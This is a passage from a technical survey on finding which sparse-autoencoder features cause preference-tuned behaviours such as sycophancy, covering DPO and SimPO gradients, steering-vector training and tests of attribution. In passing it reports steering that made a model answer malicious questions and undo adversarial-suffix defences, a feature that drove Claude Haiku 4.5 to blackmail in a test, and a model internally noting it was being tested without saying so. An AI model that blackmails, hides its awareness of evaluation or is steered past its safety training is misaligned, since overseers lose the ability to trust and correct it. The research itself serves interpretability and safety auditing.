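The subtraction can hide latents that both answers depend on. Ablating the neuroscience latent would make both answers much less likely, but the difference would be near zero, so a latent that the model needs in order to flatter anyone about brains can be missing from the top of the list. The difference also reflects any other way the two texts differ. If flattering answers tend to contain exclamation marks, latents for enthusiastic punctuation will score well, and averaging over more pairs won't remove them.

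### The gradient of the DPO loss

The slope of the DPO loss $L=-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. Changing an activation in the tuned model leaves the reference model's log-probabilities alone, so they drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_{a_t}L = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(\text{chosen})-\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(\text{rejected})\big]$$

Putting this into the attribution formula gives, for a latent on a prompt token,

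$$\delta_{\text{DPO}} = -(\nabla_{a_t}L\cdot d)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d\big) = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\delta(\text{chosen})-\delta(\text{rejected})\big]$$

So the DPO attribution of a pair is its attribution difference times the weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. Every latent gets the same weight, so for a single pair, both quantities rank the latents identically. The rankings can differ only when averaging over pairs with different margins. If the model serves as its own reference, every margin is 0, every weight is $\beta/2$, and the rankings are the same for any set of pairs. These results follow from the definitions.

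Although the margin measures change since the reference model, the reference terms vanish from its gradient, so a latent that already favoured the chosen responses before tuning gets full credit. Isolating what tuning added would require computing the attribution difference in both models and subtracting, which assumes that one SAE describes both models well enough.

### What the pair weights do to an average

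With $\beta=0.1$, the weights are:

| Margin $m$ | $\sigma(-m)$ | Weight $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.98 | 0.098 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.050 |
| 1.2 | 0.23 | 0.023 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0018 |

A pair that the model has learned well, with a margin of 4, counts about 28 times less than a pair with a margin of 0. This makes sense in training, since the model has little left to learn from the pair, but whether it makes sense for attribution depends on what one wants to know.

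Suppose tuning has taught a model to flatter, and we want to find the features responsible. The pairs that taught it may well have large margins by now. Say the agreement latent has an attribution difference of 0.30 on a pair with a margin of 4, and a formal-tone latent has a difference of 0.02 on a pair with a margin of 0. After weighting, agreement scores 0.0005 and formal tone 0.001. The agreement latent ranks second despite its much larger effect, because the model has already learned that pair.

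Saturation also makes the loss gradient underestimate the effect of ablations on well-learned pairs. If ablating a latent would take the margin from 4 back to 0, the DPO loss would rise by 0.675. The slope at 4 predicts a rise of 4 × 0.018 = 0.072, about a ninth of that. Differentiating the margin instead of the loss avoids this error, but not errors that arise inside the network. The margin's gradient is $\beta$ times the difference in log-probability gradients, so this amounts to using the plain attribution difference.

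The weights are useful for questions about future training. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (2026) scores how useful a pair still is for training by dividing the squared slope of the loss by its curvature. Apart from a small stabilising constant, this score equals $e^{-m}$, which falls faster than the DPO weight as $m$ grows. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the ranking of pairs by this score shifted substantially during training, so a DPO attribution computed at one checkpoint may not hold at the next. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) uses a similar weight to decide which pairs to label, because a label is expected to change the model only where it disagrees with the model's current preference.

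Giving more weight to pairs where the model disagrees with the label could also expose bad labels. A pair whose label contradicts the rest of the dataset will probably keep a low or negative margin, and a pair with a margin of −4 counts about 55 times as much as one with a margin of +4. A latent that ranks high because of such pairs is a clue to what is wrong with the data, but it is a poor explanation of how the tuned model behaves.

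The plain difference is the better target for a behaviour the model already shows. At the SFT checkpoint, before DPO begins, the choice doesn't matter because all pairs have equal weight.

### Length normalisation

DPO adds up the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response, so a long response usually contributes a larger gradient than a short one. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replace the sum with an average and drop the reference model. Writing $|y|$ for the number of tokens in a response, their loss is

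$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_c|}\log\pi(y_c)-\frac{\beta}{|y_r|}\log\pi(y_r)-\gamma\Big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\gamma$ a lead that the chosen response has to reach. They recommend a $\beta$ of 2 to 2.5, far above the usual values for DPO, because averages per token are much smaller than sums.

Used as an attribution target on prompt tokens, this loss gives

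$$\delta_{\text{SimPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(\gamma-m')\Big[\frac{\delta(y_c)}{|y_c|}-\frac{\delta(y_r)}{|y_r|}\Big]$$

where $m'$ is $\beta$ times the difference in average log-probability. The weight in front is again common to all latents, but the two completions now have different divisors, so the ranking can change even within one pair. Suppose a latent adds 3 nats to the log-probability of a chosen response of 300 tokens and 1.5 nats to that of a rejected response of 30 tokens. Its attribution difference is +1.5, in favour of the chosen response. Per token, it adds 0.01 to the chosen response and 0.05 to the rejected one, so SimPO gives it a negative score.

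Both signs are correct because they describe different quantities. The sum describes the odds that the model writes one whole text rather than the other, which is usually what people mean when they ask why it wrote this answer. DPO also trains on the sum. The average is closer to a measure of how well a latent predicts a typical token, and it stops long responses from dominating a ranking. It is the natural choice for a model trained with SimPO.

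The two measures often disagree in practice. Meng and colleagues found that, after DPO training, the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs. Removing length normalisation also made SimPO worse. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rate of one Mistral model fell from 21.5% to 11.9%, and its answers became about a quarter longer. In a second Mistral model, the win rate fell from 32.1% to 19.1% although the answers became slightly shorter, so longer answers were not the only cause of the declines.

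SimPO has no reference model, so its weights can differ between pairs from the start of training. With $\beta=2$ and $\gamma=1$, a pair whose average log-probabilities are −0.6 for the chosen response and −0.9 for the rejected one has a weight of 1.2. Swapping the two values raises the weight to 1.7. A researcher who wants length normalisation without unequal weights can divide each completion's score by its length and leave out the weight.

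### Features on completion tokens

All of this depends on the two completions sharing their activations, which they do only on the prompt. From the first token at which they differ, the model computes separate activations for each. (If both answers open with the same words, those words count as part of the prompt. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a similar cancellation of shared tokens in the gradients with respect to the model's parameters.)

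After that point, each activation affects only the probability of its own completion. The DPO score of an activation in the chosen response is therefore $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ times $\delta(\text{chosen})$ alone, and activations in the rejected response enter with a minus sign. There is no matching term from the other response to subtract at each token. A punctuation latent may score +2 across a long chosen response and −0.3 across a short rejected one, leaving a net score of 1.7 that is unrelated to the preference.

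Cause and effect are also harder to separate here. Once an answer has begun "You're absolutely right", the agreement latent will be active on the following tokens because the text already expresses agreement. That activity may well make the next sentence more likely, but it can't have caused the opening. Earlier tokens can also influence more of the text, so a sum over tokens favours latents that are active near the beginning.

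Averaging within each completion can reduce the effect of length. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026), which uses SAEs to select training data, does something similar for a model's own sampled responses. It projects the gradient at each response token onto the latents' decoder directions, keeps the largest values with their signs, and averages them over tokens and responses. The results are gradient scores, not attributions. It also pools activations separately over the prompt and the solution, and separating them makes sense for attribution too.

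### Existing uses of a preference loss for attribution

No published study seems to have ranked SAE latents by the gradient of the DPO loss. Comparing that ranking with one based on the attribution difference, on the same prompt tokens, would mostly test the effect of the pair weights, since the two formulas are otherwise identical.

The closest related work is *GrAInS* (2025), which computes integrated gradients of a preference-based objective for a preferred and a dispreferred response, but assigns the scores to input tokens rather than latents. The researchers tested these scores by removing tokens and measuring the difference in log-probability between the two responses. Removing tokens with strongly negative scores substantially raised the model's preference for the desired response, and removing those with strongly positive scores lowered it. The method then builds steering vectors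 from contrasting activations, so the preference gradient selects the tokens but does not directly determine the vectors' direction.

The calculation can be much simpler for a separate reward model, which typically computes its reward as the dot product of its last activation with a fixed vector $w$. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, therefore takes the dot product of $w$ with a latent's decoder direction as the reward per unit of that latent's strength. This requires no further run of the model and no Taylor approximation, so the only error comes from the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. A DPO-tuned model has no such vector, because its implicit reward is a log-probability summed over many tokens.

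Other methods use preference pairs with SAEs but don't attribute a loss. *DSPA* (2026) selects latents by their activations on chosen and rejected responses, and Ferrao and colleagues train an adapter on SAE features with the SimPO loss.

### Directions trained on a preference loss

Instead of scoring the directions in a dictionary, one can let a preference loss find a direction of its own. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, freeze the model and train one vector $v$, which they add to the activations at a single layer. They call the method bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO). At each step they draw a sign $s$, either +1 or −1, and minimise

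$$L(v) = -\log\sigma\Big(s\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_{sv}(\text{chosen})}{\pi(\text{chosen})}-\log\frac{\pi_{sv}(\text{rejected})}{\pi(\text{rejected})}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{sv}$ is the model with $sv$ added, and the unsteered model $\pi$ is the reference. With $s=+1$ this is the DPO loss, except that only the vector is trained. With $s=-1$, the loss is lower when subtracting the vector makes the model favour the rejected response.

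The vector starts at zero, so at the first step the model is its own reference and every margin is 0. The sign $s$ enters the gradient twice and cancels, which leaves

$$\nabla_v L = -\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_t\big[\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(\text{chosen})-\nabla_{a_t}\log\pi(\text{rejected})\big]$$

summed over the tokens that receive the vector. On prompt tokens, this is the gradient part of the attribution difference, so BiPO starts out like a ranking by gradient. From there it soon goes its own way. The optimiser, AdamW, rescales every coordinate, so even the first update keeps only the signs of the gradient, and after that the margins differ from zero.

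BiPO can steer a model much more effectively than averaging activations. Earlier methods appended "(A)" or "(B)" to a multiple-choice question and took the average activation difference at that letter. Cao and colleagues noticed that the model often contradicted the letter when it continued writing, so the activation there may not reflect the behaviour. For example, after the letter for keeping a hoard of gold secret, the model recommended acting with integrity. In Llama-2-7b-chat, adding the averaged vectors produced no helpful answers to malicious questions, while adding the BiPO vector produced them for 73%. Subtracting the BiPO vector cut the success rate of an adversarial suffix, text an attacker appends to break the model's safety training, from 16% to 0%. The four persona vectors they checked barely affected MMLU scores.

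A trained direction has no label, however, and can pick up anything the pairs have in common. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used BiPO to make Llama-3.1-70B more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. They trained on 15,896 examples with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and chose a vector at layer 31 from 32 candidates. Each unit of the vector raised relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale, with little loss of coherence. But sycophancy rose too, from 36.9% with 1.5 units subtracted to 88.6% with 1.5 units added. Perhaps warmth and flattery share a direction in this model, or perhaps the warmer responses in the training pairs were also more flattering. The vector alone can't show which explanation is right, but a list of latents with separate scores might.

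Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, object to BiPO's reference model. A steering target is often something the model would almost never write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and they argue that a loss tied to the original model holds the vector back. Their alternative, reference-free preference steering (RePS), averages log-probabilities over tokens as SimPO does. When the vector is added, the loss rewards the model for preferring a response $y^c$ that contains the concept to an ordinary response $y$:

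$$\Delta^+ = \frac{\beta^+}{|y^c|}\log\pi_{v}(y^c)-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_{v}(y)$$

The other half of the loss removes the direction from the activations instead of subtracting a multiple of it, and rewards the opposite preference. Training minimises $-\log\sigma(\Delta^+)-\log\sigma(\Delta^-)$, where $\Delta^-$ is the corresponding quantity for the second half. So RePS trains a direction for both steering and ablation. (At test time it still suppresses a concept by adding the vector with a negative factor, as *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) also describes.)

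"Reference-free" is not quite accurate, because the factor $\beta^+$ depends on the unsteered model. It is that model's log-probability for $y$ minus its log-probability for $y^c$, or 1, whichever is larger. If these log-probabilities are −60 for $y$ and −180 for $y^c$, $\beta^+$ is 120. If the responses are equally long, the coefficient on the gradient for $y^c$ is then 120 times the coefficient on the gradient for $y$, so this half of the loss behaves almost like the log-loss of one completion. That may be good for forcing an unlikely concept into a text, but an attribution target with this weighting would lose most of the contrast that makes a pair useful.

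Wu and colleagues trained a vector for each of hundreds of concepts, with 72 pairs per concept, and had a judge model score the steered answers from 0 to 2 for the concept, the instruction and fluency together:

| Steering method | Gemma-2-2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 |
| Log-loss of the steered response | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.698 | 1.075 |

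BiPO does badly here but well in the tests of Cao and colleagues, probably largely because their targets, such as flattery and power-seeking, are things a chat model might say unprompted. It would not normally mention apple trees in an answer about tax, as the tests here require. The advantage of RePS over plain log-loss shrinks in larger models, with scores of 1.269 for RePS and 1.228 for log-loss in Gemma-3-27B. Like all steering results, these scores measure only the effects a direction can have.

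### Whether DPO acts as a single steering vector

If a vector trained on the DPO loss can reproduce a preference, DPO itself may do little more than add a vector. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues this and concludes that DPO teaches models how to behave but not what to believe. If this is right, attribution would be easy, because there would be only one direction to explain.

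Their argument starts from an identity. Let $h$ be the final hidden state, the last vector before the model computes its next-token probabilities, and let $e_y$ be the output vector for token $y$. The log-probability of $y$ is $h\cdot e_y$ minus a normalising term that is the same for all tokens. For two candidate next tokens, that term cancels:

$$\log\pi(y_c)-\log\pi(y_r) = h\cdot(e_{y_c}-e_{y_r})$$

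The gradient of this difference with respect to $h$ is the constant vector $e_{y_c}-e_{y_r}$. For longer responses, as *MetaSteer* (2026) also notes, this identity holds exactly only for the final hidden state at the position that predicts the first differing token. After that position, the two responses have different hidden states, so their normalising terms no longer cancel. At an earlier layer, the gradient passes through the rest of the network, so it depends on the prompt.

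Even where the identity is exact, it gives a different vector for each pair. If one pair diverges at "No" against "Yes" and another at "First" against "Sure", their vectors are $e_{\text{No}}-e_{\text{Yes}}$ and $e_{\text{First}}-e_{\text{Sure}}$, and the identity does not imply that these are parallel. Raina and colleagues say that the updates occupy few dimensions if the vectors cluster around a few behaviours, but whether they cluster is an empirical question.

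For evidence, they trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with DPO on two public preference datasets and recorded the shift in the final hidden state on each held-out prompt. Their steering vector is the average of these shifts. (The paper later writes it as $e_{y_c}-e_{y_r}$, which is the difference between one pair's output vectors rather than a model's average shift.) Individual shifts mostly had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average, and the second-largest singular value of the collected shifts was typically less than a tenth of the largest. Subtracting the average from the tuned model's hidden states nearly restored the original behaviour on their measures.

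These results show that the shifts have a large common component, but the rest may still be important. A cosine of 0.94 leaves a perpendicular part with 34% of the shift's length, which could contain what DPO taught about particular kinds of prompt. The small singular value means only that no second direction is widely shared. The subtraction test is also weaker than it looks, because when the shifts nearly equal their average, subtracting that average will bring the hidden states close to the original ones, whatever caused the shifts.

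A constant vector is also limited at this point in the network because it adds the same amount to a given token's score on every prompt. It could make "Sorry" more likely for all requests, but any distinction between harmful and harmless ones has to come from the scores the model already computes. At a middle layer, where most SAE work takes place, a constant vector can have effects that depend on the prompt, but the identity no longer supports the claim there.

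Evidence from image generation suggests that a constant vector can sometimes reproduce much of the effect of tuning, but that the average change in activations is an unreliable way to find that vector. *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) compares this average with constant vectors fitted by training, in image models tuned with reinforcement learning rather than DPO. The fitted vectors recovered far more of the improvement from tuning on every model and test set. For PickScore, a measure of image preference, the average had nearly the right direction but was too short. For rendering text in images, it had the wrong direction, and the part of the fitted vector at right angles to it kept 96% of the fitted vector's gain.

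## Testing whether the selected features cause the behaviour

An attribution score is a prediction about ablation, and a researcher can test it directly on the hundred or so latents that score highest.

The measured effect should have the predicted sign and roughly the predicted size. It should also appear on prompts that weren't used to select the latents, because picking the top few of millions favours latents that scored high by chance. If 2 million latents had no effect and their average scores were independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would still lie about five standard deviations above zero. The edit should leave the model's other abilities intact, since an edit that leaves the model unable to write a sentence also removes flattery. Editing the selected latents should change the behaviour more than editing random ones, because a large enough edit in almost any direction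 changes what a model writes.

### Attribution difference against activation difference

Wang and colleagues shortlisted latents by activation difference, steered a model with each one, and had a language model grade the answers. Steering and grading take too much computation to repeat for millions of latents, so a latent missing from the shortlist is never tested. Dupre la Tour and Mossing kept the steering and grading but used attribution to make the shortlist, and compared the latents it selected with those chosen by activation difference.

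Their first case was a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also become misaligned on other subjects. They collected prompts that this model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, sampled 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned answers, and took the 100 latents with the largest attribution difference. The second case was a model that sometimes validates a simulated user's beliefs when it should not. They sampled 148 pairs from it and made a second list of 100 latents. They then subtracted each latent's direction in the misaligned model and added it in a separate model without the behaviour. GPT-5 graded the results.

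The baseline was the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned and aligned models. In both cases, and for both kinds of steering, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour than the baseline did, and its latents had a larger average effect. Many of them had effects outside the typical range for random latents.

The activation baseline also needs a second, closely related model that lacks the behaviour. The attribution difference needs only the model under study, as long as it shows the behaviour on only some attempts. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect the activation difference to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which changes many things unrelated to the behaviour. Preference tuning is usually broad, while the health model's training was narrow, so the comparison may understate the advantage of attribution for a DPO model.

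The same latent had the largest attribution difference in both cases. Of the latents on either list, it also steered the model most strongly toward each behaviour, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the aligned model showed no misalignment beforehand. The tokens it promotes include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It activates most strongly on political arguments, often heated, and answers steered with it are aggressive and often violent in tone. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

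Oddly, a feature for provocation makes a model validate users more, perhaps because both behaviours involve over-the-top language. But a feature that makes all text more extreme would also raise the score for any behaviour that a grader recognises by its extremeness, whether or not the feature had caused the original answers. Its high attribution difference is some evidence that it did contribute to them. Mean ablation in the misaligned models would test this more directly, by showing how much of the behaviour disappears. The post instead subtracts a multiple of the direction, which can push the feature well below its usual level. It reports no ablations and does not measure the effect of steering on other abilities.

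### Predicted and measured effects

Guo and colleagues tested whether the scores are accurate. They used four models, each with an SAE at one layer, and eleven tasks with short answers, such as naming capitals, giving antonyms and adding numbers. They chose latents using 7,063 prompts and measured effects on another 1,755.

They compared attribution with a linear probe, which regresses the answer's log-probability on a latent's activation. If the log-probability is 0.5 higher for each extra unit of activation across ordinary prompts, the probe predicts that adding a unit by steering will raise the log-probability by 0.5. A probe uses only the natural variation in the data, so it needs no gradients.

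| Model | Attribution as a share of the probe's prediction (median) | Right sign for ablation: gradient | Right sign for ablation: probe | Attribution ranked the strongest latent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% | 4 of 6 cases |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.2% | 91% | 22% | 4 of 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.8% | 93% | 17% | 4 of 9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 97% | 35% | 4 of 4 |

When Guo and colleagues steered by small amounts, attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly, while the probe typically overstated it by a factor of 130 to 400. The match mostly confirms that the gradients are correct, since a derivative describes the effect of a tiny step. Larger steps are a harder test, and attribution still predicted the right sign for nearly every latent when the step was as large as the latent's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the measured effect differed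 from the prediction by more than half for most latents. Steering experiments often use strengths in this range, so a score can identify a useful latent but still predict the effect of strong steering poorly.

The probe seems to predict the sign of a latent's effect less accurately than random guessing, partly because the comparison counts a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe uses only the last token of the prompt, so it predicts zero effect for a latent that is inactive there, even if the latent matters at earlier tokens.

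The last column of the table shows how often each method gave the top rank to the candidate latent with the largest steering effect. Attribution did so in 16 of the 28 cases, the probe in one, and FDFI, a more elaborate statistical measure of feature importance, in three. In the "Turkish" example, ablating the latent that FDFI ranked first barely changed the answer's probability, although it changed the activations four times as much as ablating the latent that did matter.

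Guo and colleagues also selected sets of up to ten latents per task and ablated each set on new prompts. For every task in every model, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. This held after adjusting for the size of the edit. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by FDFI in three models, but smaller effects in Gemma-2-2B. They designed this comparison after seeing their aggregate results, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. It also ignores the sign of the effect, so a set that suppresses an answer counts as much as one that supports it.

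### Why a probe and an intervention disagree

The main theorem in the same paper splits the gap between the two predictions exactly into three terms:

$$\text{probe} - \text{attribution} = \text{Stein residual} + \text{omitted-variable term} - \text{edit-gradient covariance}$$

The Stein residual comes from curvature. A probe fits one straight line across all prompts, whereas attribution averages the slopes at the individual prompts. Suppose the output is $\sigma(x)$, and $x$ is 0 on half of the prompts and 6 on the other half. The line through the two points has a slope of 0.083, but the average of the slopes at those points is 0.126. (For a full reset from 6 to 0, the line is actually the better guide, because the first-order estimate fails on the plateau.)

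An omitted-variable term appears when the intervention changes something other than what varied in the data. If two latents are always equally active and only the second affects the output, a probe on the first attributes the whole effect to it, but steering with it does nothing. Correlated latents are common in preference data. When chosen responses tend to have both headings and safety warnings, for example, a probe can attribute the effect of the warnings to a heading latent. Token positions cause the same problem, because the probe reads one position while ablation edits many. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the latents that FDFI selected had a real attribution under ablation, but the probe predicted roughly zero for them.

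The edit-gradient covariance matters for ablation because the size of the edit depends on how active the latent is. Suppose a latent has a strength of 10 on one prompt in ten and is inactive on the rest. The output's slope along it is 0.5 on that prompt and 0 elsewhere. Ablation lowers the output by 5 on that prompt, or by 0.5 on average across all ten. Multiplying the average strength of 1 by the average slope of 0.05 gives only 0.05. SAE latents are inactive most of the time by design, so the error from multiplying averages can be large. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

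Under steering, the Stein residual was typically 58–92% as large as the probe's coefficient, and the omitted-variable term was 41–59% as large, so correcting only one of these errors would not make the probe reliable. The same errors affect a comparison of average activations on flattering and non-flattering text, because the difference between the averages is a rescaled probe coefficient. Guo and colleagues also prove that, in general, activation data alone cannot determine an intervention's effect.

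### Different signals for detection and intervention

A probe can recognise a concept well even if it predicts the effects of interventions badly. In *Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection*, Drechsel and Herbold (2026) measured both abilities on 15 tasks in ten models with 70 million to 9 billion parameters. For each concept, such as a pronoun's gender or a text's language, they constructed single features from activations, from gradients with respect to activations, or from gradients with respect to parameters.

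They turned each of these signals into a feature in two ways. They averaged the differences between contrasting examples, such as the same sentence with "she" and with "he". They also trained a small network to compress the signal into a single number and predict the difference from it. When applied to parameter gradients, this network is GRADIEND, a method they had introduced earlier. It gives a direction for permanently editing the model's parameters.

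Their detection score measures how well a feature separates texts with the concept from texts without it. Their intervention score is the average shift in the target word's probability when they strengthened or weakened the feature. To exclude edits that work by damaging the model, they allowed only edit strengths that kept a general measure of language modelling at 99% or more of its original value.

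Averaged activations did best at detection, and averaged parameter gradients did best at intervention. Averaged activation gradients had about twice the intervention effect of averaged activations, although both methods add a vector to the activations. This advantage largely disappeared when the researchers did not pick the best layer. Apart from its sign, an averaged activation gradient is the gradient part of the attribution difference for two possible next words. The result therefore supports the view that gradients find directions that can change an output, but it is weaker evidence about which features actually produced one.

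Interventions on SAE latents were the weakest of all, shifting the probability by an average of 0.05. But Drechsel and Herbold chose each latent for how well it detected the concept, so this result is stronger evidence against that selection method than against SAEs. Also, the activations for "she" and "he" differ only once the word is in the text, but an intervention has to act before the model writes it. When they chose SAE latents from activations just before the word, the average shift rose to 0.075, still far below that of the gradient methods. All of these interventions target a single word, so the results may not carry over to a long flattering answer.

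Even for steering, considering activation when choosing features may help keep side effects small. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares two ways of choosing SAE features to steer an image model, by gradient alone or by gradient times activation. With only the few most sensitive features, the gradient alone did slightly better. As the number of features grew, weighting by activation made the edits increasingly more selective for the target than using the gradient alone. Most of the features chosen by gradient alone were absent from the image.

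### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

A quick standard test can measure a latent's effect instead of estimating it with gradients. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, list the 20 tokens that a latent's decoder direction most promotes when fed straight into the model's output layer. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they run the model on the words "In my experience," while strongly amplifying the latent, and measure the probability and rank of whichever listed token the model ranks highest.

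Latents seldom have both a high input score and a high output score. One latent that responds to the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero, and steering strongly with it makes the model repeat the word "school". A latent for "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. In the two Gemma 2 models studied, latents with high input scores are mostly in early layers and latents with high output scores are mostly in late layers.

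Keeping only latents with an output score above 0.9 roughly doubled the number of listed tokens in the steered text, from 0.5–0.6 per sample to 1.1–1.4. Random subsets of the same size gave no significant improvement. This test is partly circular because the score and the outcome both depend on the same list of tokens. Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark in which a judge model rates steered answers. In Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised the SAE's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, but only from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Asking for the concept in the prompt scores about 1.07. The "2–3x" improvement in their abstract appears to be relative to the lower SAE scores reported in the AxBench paper.

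The output score needs one run of the model per latent, so with 2 million latents, a faster method would have to narrow them down first. A more serious limitation is that the score is based on characteristic words. Latents in middle layers tended to score low on both measures, and a latent for agreeing with the user might have a large effect on whole answers without promoting any particular token.

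*Look Before You Steer* (2026) uses a measure that doesn't depend on a word list. It keeps the 300 latents that are active more often on the task's prompts than on neutral ones, fixes each at a set strength, and discards those that barely change the next-token probabilities. Passing this test shows that a latent affects the model's output, but not that it has the intended effect. Among the remaining latents, the share that did not respond within the range of strengths tested ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. A failed steering test may therefore only mean that the steering was too weak.

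Testing latents one at a time can also miss a concept that the SAE has split among several latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting latents by statistical score alone was not the best choice for steering. Latents whose directions were similar to a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about equally well, so adding these neighbours can improve the selection.

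Conversely, features with nearly identical descriptions can have different effects. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features for "green" that are both active when someone asks the model what colour grass is. Suppressing one changes the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other has no effect. The second feature connects to later features for hexadecimal colour codes, and suppressing it when the question is about the hex value of green changes the answer to the code for blue. A feature that has no effect on one prompt may therefore still affect the answer to another.

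Anthropic then gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and asked it to guess which feature in each group would affect a given answer. When it saw the texts that activate each feature most, it scored 0.457, where 0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Adding the tokens that each feature promotes and its connections to later features improved the score to 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the result suggests that a feature's label is an unreliable guide to its causal role. In a related experiment, only one of several features concerning desperation made Claude Haiku 4.5 resort to blackmail in a test scenario that it normally refuses to take part in.

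### Effects that the model does not normally produce

An intervention can reliably cause a behaviour through a route that the model doesn't use on its own. This risk is greatest for directions trained to have a large effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz studied it with distributed alignment search (DAS), which runs a model on one sentence and replaces part of an activation with the same part from a second sentence. DAS trains a direction so that copying only the part along that direction produces the second sentence's answer. Copying the whole activation involves no training, so they used its effect to measure what the network itself does at that point.

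At the last activation before the output, copying the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the input. The comparison covered 1,124 cases across fourteen models in which some single direction could exceed this full effect. DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss exceeded it in 1,096 of them, and its median effect ranged from 1.6 to 3 times the full effect, depending on the model. Changing only the loss, to a squared error aimed at the full effect, typically brought DAS within about 3% of it, so most of the excess came from the training objective.

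The discrepancy can be much larger inside the network. When Qwen2.5-0.5B processed a film review, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 moved the answer by 9% of the full effect, while copying only the part along the trained direction moved it by 86%. Almost all of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights fixed, so the direction acted mainly by changing where later layers attend. Testing on new prompts does not reveal the problem, because a shift that is the same for every prompt also affects them.

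One reply is that the whole activation is an unfair reference, since it may contain a second difference between the sentences that has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz checked this for grammar tasks in which the two subjects were different words and also differed in number. When they used pairs that differed only in number, the excess was about the same. The interpretation is still open to dispute. Makelov and colleagues attributed an earlier case to a dormant pathway in the network, but other researchers contest that account.

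Another reply is that, for control, it doesn't matter whether the model ever uses that route. A developer who can stop a model from flattering users, without side effects, may not care. But it matters a great deal for explanation, and also for tracing a behaviour to training data, because the data presumably shaped the route the model does use.

This objection applies to steering vectors trained with BiPO or RePS, because their losses keep falling as the preference grows. It applies less to SAE directions, which are trained to reconstruct activations rather than to change outputs, but choosing the top 100 of 2 million latents by attribution also favours large effects. The same comparison would work as a check on mean ablation if the entire activation were also replaced with its average. If ablating one latent changes the loss more than replacing the entire activation does, the latent's score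 overstates the layer's net contribution.

### Attribution and text descriptions of activations

Laboratories have become less interested in explaining completely how a model works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic toward work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output reveals less.

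Lindsey reports that decomposing a model into fully understood parts has proved difficult, but translating activations into text works well enough to support monitors that Anthropic already uses in production. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from that description. The training uses reinforcement learning to make the rebuilt activation match the original. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases where the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

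A text description requires no dictionary, pairs of completions or prior idea of what is wrong, so it is well suited to finding unexpected problems. But the training rewards accurate reconstruction, so a description can mention something that the model represents without acting on it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to corroborate their audit findings. Attribution starts from a known behaviour and estimates what contributed to it, which fits another priority on Lindsey's list, finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour. On a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with access to the text descriptions did better than the baselines. Dupre la Tour and Mossing did not run a comparable test of the attribution difference.

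## Why a few examples can be enough

Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked 2 million latents using 35 pairs of answers in one case and 148 in the other. The top of the list was not mostly noise, even though one would normally expect it to be with so many candidates and so little data. Gradients, pairing and the structure of the model could each help explain why. No study seems to have measured how much each contributes, but they have different limits, so it helps to consider them separately.

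### What one backward pass measures
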